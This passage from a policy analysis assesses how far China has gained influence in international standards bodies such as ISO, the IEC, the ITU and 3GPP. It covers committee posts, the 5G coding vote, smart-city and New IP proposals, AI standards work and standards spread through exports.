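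De La Bruyère wrote in her 2022 chapter that tit-for-tat competition over standards was unlikely to succeed. In 2020, she had similarly told the Commission that Washington should not match Chinese investments in Africa one for one. She argued that China's approach was designed to defeat a rival that competes on the same terms, and that the United States has no comparable control over its companies. She also warned against automatically raising research budgets. The Commission's 2025 plan for a government laboratory to spread American standards is in tension with that advice, which is another reason not to treat the Commission's recommendations as Horizon's.

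Limits on Chinese participation are the most confrontational of these remedies, and industry replies that they can drive American companies out of standards meetings. The United States tested this more or less by accident in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. Companies then needed a licence to give Huawei technology covered by American export controls. Engineers share technical details with everyone present at a standards meeting, and Huawei attended most of the important telecommunications meetings. American companies couldn't be sure what their engineers were allowed to say, so some held back, while Huawei continued to participate.

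In June 2020 the department changed the rule to let companies share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence, because the government did not want the listing to keep Americans from contributing to standards. The exemption left doubts about other Chinese companies on the list. In September 2022 the department extended it to all listed organisations and added some software.

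This is good evidence for the industry's reply, since the government that imposed the restriction had to loosen it twice. It does not show how many proposals Americans withheld, or whether Huawei won any decision as a result. The department also did not design the listing as a standards policy. If a standards body expelled Chinese delegates outright, Americans would know what they could say, but the excluded companies would keep their patents and home market, and could write a competing specification.

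### AI standards and rival groupings

In June 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include helping to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in international bodies to counter authoritarian influence, which requires Americans to stay in those bodies and argue their case.

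China has been active in the same forums. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a United Nations meeting on 5 May 2026 as part of a Chinese diplomatic offensive on AI governance. Two months later China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation. It began with 29 members and had 38 by August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

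Washington has its own grouping, Pax Silica, meant to protect supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Kazakhstan, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). The State Department had also drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI that countries joining China's framework would lose their place in the American coalition. Reuters reported the contents of the draft, and Qi and Yin (2026) relayed its account in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

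The experts whom Qi and Yin quote call this a futile gamble that could split the world's AI supply chains. The risk is real for technical standards, even though a Chinese state newspaper would be expected to print such a claim. A specification is more useful to everyone when more manufacturers follow it, and ISO and 3GPP are useful because rivals attend the same meetings. The American draft concerns political coalitions and would not by itself remove any country from those bodies. But a government that Washington excluded from its coalition would have more reason to buy Chinese systems and accept the specifications that come with them.

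## Has China gained control of standards bodies?

China has not gained control of any major standards body, though it holds many more posts and makes many more proposals than it did twenty years ago. It comes closest in the ITU, where Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored more than half of the submissions on telecommunications standards in 2021.

### Posts in ISO and the IEC

*The China Model*, a section of the Commission's 2020 annual report, states that China had almost no leadership presence in the three largest standards bodies before 2006. By 2020 China led 64 of the roughly 740 ISO committees and subcommittees in which it took part, about 9 percent, while the United States led 104. In the IEC, China led 11 of 186, compared with 26 of 170 for the United States.

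A country leads an ISO committee when its national member holds the secretariat and so runs the committee's business. Below the committees, working groups of experts, each led by a convenor, do the drafting. ISO (2024) gives figures for both kinds of post as of the end of 2023. Older figures come from *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), the study that Congress had told NIST to arrange. It was produced by Exovera, which belongs to the American defence contractor SOSi.

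| Posts held | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ISO committees and subcommittees, end of 2012 (Exovera) | 51 | 119 |
| ISO committees and subcommittees, 2020 (the Commission) | 64 | 104 |
| ISO committees and subcommittees, end of 2023 (ISO) | 81 | 93 |
| ISO working groups, end of 2012 (Exovera) | 75 | 534 |
| ISO working groups, end of 2023 (ISO) | 292 | 416 |
| IEC committees and subcommittees, 2020 (the Commission) | 11 | 26 |

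The United States' lead over China in ISO committee leadership posts shrank from 68 to 12 in eleven years, and nearly half of that change came from the United States giving up posts. At the end of 2023 China led 81 of 766 committees and subcommittees, or just under 11 percent, level with Japan and behind Germany (133), the United States and France. A speaker quoted in *China deepens standards cooperation* (Cheng, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the share at around 10 percent and said Chinese experts sat on about 99 percent of ISO's technical committees. So China takes part in almost all of these committees, but its share of the leadership has grown little since 2020.

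China has gained working group convenors faster than secretariats, from 226 at the end of 2021 to 292 two years later. That should worry a hawk more than the secretariats do, because the working groups draft the standards.

The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* describes China as the most active participant across ISO and the IEC, with five to 17 times as many leadership posts as it once had. Increases of this size are easier to reach when the starting number is very small.

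### Posts, proposals and adopted standards

A leadership post gives its holder some influence over the agenda and the pace of work, but the members still vote. A proposal is a sign of effort. An adopted standard has won enough members' agreement, but companies may still ignore it. Posts, proposals and adopted standards measure different things, and the records make it hard to connect them. ISO doesn't say who wrote a standard, and the ITU removes the editors' names from the final text, so Exovera had to reconstruct authorship from archived web pages, Chinese news reports and the ITU's records of work in progress.

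In 2012 Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 448 submissions to the ITU's telecommunications study groups, 29 percent of the total. In 2021 they sponsored 1,055, or 53 percent, while the American share stayed at around a tenth. Seven of the eight organisations that each supported more than 100 work items were Chinese. But China chaired only one study group in the period that began in 2022, down from two in the previous period. Exovera's explanation is that China participates in very large numbers where there is no limit, as with submissions and supporting memberships, but does no better than other active countries where it has to compete for a post.

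Adoption by the ITU is a poor test of a standard's quality. Of the 2,766 work items from 2017 to 2022 that Exovera examined, members formally refused only two, although others were discontinued. A count of adopted ITU standards is therefore little more informative than a count of proposals.

The counts can also understate Chinese influence. China held no formal leadership post in the relevant ISO/IEC working groups on the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices connected to networks. But its experts wrote the field's 2018 reference architecture, which describes the parts of such a system and how they fit together. Exovera found that China often writes these early, general documents, which later standards build on. Writing them is better evidence of influence than the number of submissions.

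SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China’s International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* reports an official Chinese count of 1,079 finished international standards whose development China led during the plan, or a little over 200 a year. ISO alone published about 1,500 documents a year between 2021 and 2023, so China would have led about one in seven of them even if all its standards had been ISO ones. Compass Lexecon's *China’s Evolution in International Standardization* gives 62 Chinese-proposed IEC standards in 2012 and 368 in 2021, apparently a running total.

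Cash rewards explain some of the volume of Chinese proposals. ChemChina, a state-owned chemical company, offered annual awards of 400,000 renminbi, about $56,500, for research that made a clear technical contribution to the company or contributed to international standards. Work on domestic standards earned half as much. In 2022 a Beijing district offered up to 30,000 renminbi to any organisation that helped to write an international standard. The Commission judged the rewards "more of a nuisance than a threat" to American economic interests, because other countries quickly reject the weak proposals they produce. It made an exception for science ministry grants that follow China's industrial policy. The Commission's reasoning applies less well to the ITU, where weak proposals have a better chance because members seldom reject proposals outright.

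### The 5G vote

The Commission's main example of bloc voting is 3GPP's choice of coding methods for 5G, which let a receiver correct errors in a radio signal. Huawei backed one method and Qualcomm, the American chip designer, backed another. In an early round, many companies favoured a compromise that combined the two. According to the Commission, the Chinese companies then all switched to Huawei's proposal, including Lenovo, which had first voted for Qualcomm's.

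The Commission concludes that the Chinese government requires such votes. The switch is good evidence of coordination or pressure, but it doesn't show who applied the pressure.

Huawei got part of what it wanted. The 5G specification uses polar codes, which Huawei championed, for the control channel, which carries the network's instructions. It uses LDPC codes, which Qualcomm favoured, for the data channel, which carries users' traffic. 3GPP's rules make such a split likely. LeidenAsiaCentre explains that 3GPP members seek consensus and need 71 percent approval if they vote. A bloc with 30 percent of the vote could therefore stop a proposal, but it would need many foreign allies to pass one.

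Sending more delegates and submitting more proposals still helps in meetings. Before a March 2018 meeting, the Swedish company Ericsson complained that Huawei was flooding the agenda and sending 40 delegates to Ericsson's 25. The two companies agreed to cap the number of proposals per meeting, though the cap was higher than Ericsson thought reasonable. A smaller delegation can't follow every discussion, so flooding the agenda could work even if most of the proposals failed.

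Patents give a rough measure of the commercial result. LeidenAsiaCentre cites a 2020 analysis in which Huawei held about 15 percent of the patents declared for 5G and ZTE another 12 percent. Huawei was the largest single holder by this count, though the ranking that Ding cited put it third. Other companies held almost three quarters of the patents, and some analysts thought Huawei's were less central to the standard than those of Qualcomm, Nokia and Ericsson.

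### Smart cities

Smart-city systems use cameras, sensors and location data to manage things like traffic, energy and policing. China wanted standing groups to write standards for these systems. In 2015 the ITU set up such a group with the support of countries that had bought Chinese systems, according to the Commission. The United States and others objected that the technology was immature or that other bodies already covered it. Member states decide such questions in the ITU, so China could use its diplomatic ties. Between 2017 and 2020 Chinese organisations took part in 246 submissions to the group, compared with 108 for South Korea and 35 for the United States.

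The Commission contrasted this with ISO and the IEC, which it said had rejected Chinese proposals for a smart-city group. But Exovera reports that JTC 1, the information technology committee that ISO and the IEC run jointly, accepted a Chinese proposal for a study group in November 2013, the year China made it. Chinese experts served as the group's convenor and secretary. In October 2015, at a meeting in Beijing, JTC 1 voted to create a permanent working group. Every convenor and secretary up to 2022 was Chinese.

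This case doesn't fit the Commission's contrast between a compliant ITU and a resistant ISO and IEC, though the Commission may have had other proposals in mind. China won in JTC 1 under the ordinary rules, by proposing the work early and persuading the other national members to back it.

In the ITU, Chinese editors also wrote the smart-city vocabulary and led the work on all the standards for performance indicators. Exovera argues that whoever controls the indicators can shape what cities expect, including how much security and data sharing they accept. That is plausible, but it depends on whether cities use the indicators when they buy equipment, and we can't infer that from the number of Chinese editors.

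### Huawei's new internet protocol

In 2019 Huawei asked the ITU to study a successor to the Internet Protocol, the rules networks use to address and route data. Huawei called the idea New IP and developed it with China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry. The Commission, relying on a Financial Times report of March 2020, described New IP as an alternative standard that would give internet providers complete oversight of every connected device.

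LeidenAsiaCentre, which used New IP as a case study in 2021, found serious errors in the newspaper's account. Huawei had asked for research into future networks, and its technical paper was too sketchy to be a standard. The plan did include a command to cut off traffic to or from an address, which Huawei said was a defence against attacks that flood a network with traffic. LeidenAsiaCentre also pointed out that China already censors and shuts down the internet at home under the existing protocol.

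There was still a good reason to object to New IP. It would have moved work on the internet's protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body of technical experts with little Chinese participation, to the ITU, a body of governments. The IETF, which maintains the existing protocol, and other critics argued that New IP would duplicate existing work and could split the internet into networks that didn't connect properly. Huawei and its partners renamed the proposal in July 2020, but in December an ITU study group voted to accept no New IP work and banned discussion of it until March 2022.

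China lost in the body where the Commission thought China had the most influence. The ITU usually seeks consensus among governments, which worked against a proposal that powerful members strongly opposed. Even if the ITU had approved a text, the companies that run the internet would have had to accept it, and they have been slow to adopt agreed changes. The current version of the Internet Protocol dates from a 1998 draft, yet only a third of visits to Google's network used it in January 2021.

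### How well the bodies resist pressure

LeidenAsiaCentre concluded in 2021 that China's influence was not decisive in any major standards body and was unlikely to become so in the foreseeable future. It based this forecast on a survey of the bodies and their rules, and did not trace individual standards from proposal to use.

Exovera's study has more data and a slightly more worried tone. It estimated that, among new ITU work items that listed supporters, the likelihood of having a Chinese one rose from 60 percent in January 2017 to 78 percent five years later. Exovera also reported that most industry experts trusted the rules of ISO and the IEC to prevent any one country from gaining outsized influence, but saw the ITU as the exception. Those opinions come partly from comments that industry associations sent to NIST, and some of those associations wanted looser limits on working with Huawei.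 Exovera expected China's gains to be uneven and advised governments to watch particular subcommittees.

One of its cases supports that advice. China was lead editor of two draft ISO/IEC standards for testing the security of quantum key distribution, a method of sharing encryption keys. A centre overseen by the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, helped lead the work. Industry experts told NIST that such a participant was unlikely to slip a weakness into a standard, since others examine the text. It is still reasonable for those reviewers to examine these drafts closely.

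The ITU is no longer led by a Chinese national. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer who had worked there since 1986, was elected secretary-general in 2014 and again in 2018. Critics accused him of favouring Beijing because he defended Huawei and the ITU signed a letter of intent on the Belt and Road. But the ITU stopped Huawei's New IP proposal while he was in office, so having a Chinese secretary-general did not guarantee Huawei the result it wanted.

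In 2022 member states elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed him. She won re-election unopposed in Doha in November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. Alexander (2026) reports in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that the other four top posts went to candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. China won seats on the ITU's 48-member Council and on the 12-member board that settles disputes over radio frequencies. Alexander, a former American official who managed the handover of internet oversight to an international community, thinks the fight over internet governance is fading, but some governments' proposals at the conference still concerned the ITU's role in internet addresses and domain names.

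### Artificial intelligence

ISO and the IEC do much of their AI work in SC 42, a subcommittee of their joint technical committee, JTC 1. In January 2020 China led none of JTC 1's 22 subcommittees, while the United States led seven and Japan five. Chinese organisations have, however, led work on individual documents. In May 2019 ISO and the IEC approved a proposal led by iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company, for an overview of computational approaches to AI. The United States put iFlytek on its Entity List that October over abuses in Xinjiang, but work on the overview continued and it was published in December 2021. It was reportedly the first ISO/IEC technical report on AI that China had led. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also led a project on labelling emotions in data, for use in computers that respond to emotions.

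SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* describes a November meeting in Chengdu with more than 100 delegates, including 29 from China. There China promoted a new temporary group on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain. China's leadership of smart-city standards began with a similar exploratory group, but such groups cannot issue standards themselves and may not lead to any.

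China has been prominent in the ITU's work on standards for visual surveillance. LeidenAsiaCentre found twelve projects under one ITU heading, including requirements for facial recognition, and Chinese editors were responsible for all of them. Critics worried that developing countries would adopt the resulting standards as policy. LeidenAsiaCentre replied that an ISO/IEC group led by ANSI had already published 131 standards on biometrics, many of which were probably just as usable for surveillance.

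The ITU, where China makes the most submissions, is likely to do more work on AI. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, governments at the Doha conference made standards for AI security and interoperability a priority.

None of these published documents gives Chinese companies an advantage like that of a 5G patent, because an AI system can work without following an overview of computational approaches or a scheme for labelling emotions. A facial-recognition standard could matter more if public buyers required it and Chinese products already complied, but the number of Chinese editors doesn't establish either condition.

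### What China exports

Hawks can answer that committee counts leave out China's largest gains, the de facto standards that spread with its exports. Exovera expected exports to bring China steadier gains than the standards bodies would. It cited an estimate that Huawei built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. It also cited 398 reported exports of Chinese smart-city technology to 106 countries, from a 2020 report by its parent company for the Commission. Experience abroad also helps Chinese delegates in committee, because they can point to systems already in use.

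Huawei's market share in Africa doesn't show that Chinese standards have spread there. Its 4G networks follow 3GPP's specifications, which is why phones from other makers work on them. Dependence on Huawei can still be serious, since an operator may find it costly to leave and LeidenAsiaCentre expects buyers to keep choosing compatible equipment from the same supplier.

China's own standards have a poor record abroad. Neither TD-SCDMA, its 3G mobile standard, nor WAPI, its alternative to Wi-Fi, caught on internationally. In 2021 LeidenAsiaCentre judged that China lacked the market power to turn domestic standards into de facto international ones, though it thought this might change for new technologies with no established rival.

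Farming is a clearer case of exported standards, though on a small scale. The Commission cited Chinese state media reports that demonstration areas in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar covered nearly 5,000 acres and produced 20 technical standards. The Commission also said exported infrastructure might benefit China's military, but reported that Chinese military analysts considered the standards for commercial ports far too low for the navy's needs.

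The hawkish argument is probably strongest for railways and power grids. A country that builds a whole line or grid to Chinese specifications can't replace it piece by piece as easily as an operator can change the phones on its network. Its adoption of those specifications also won't show up in ISO voting records.
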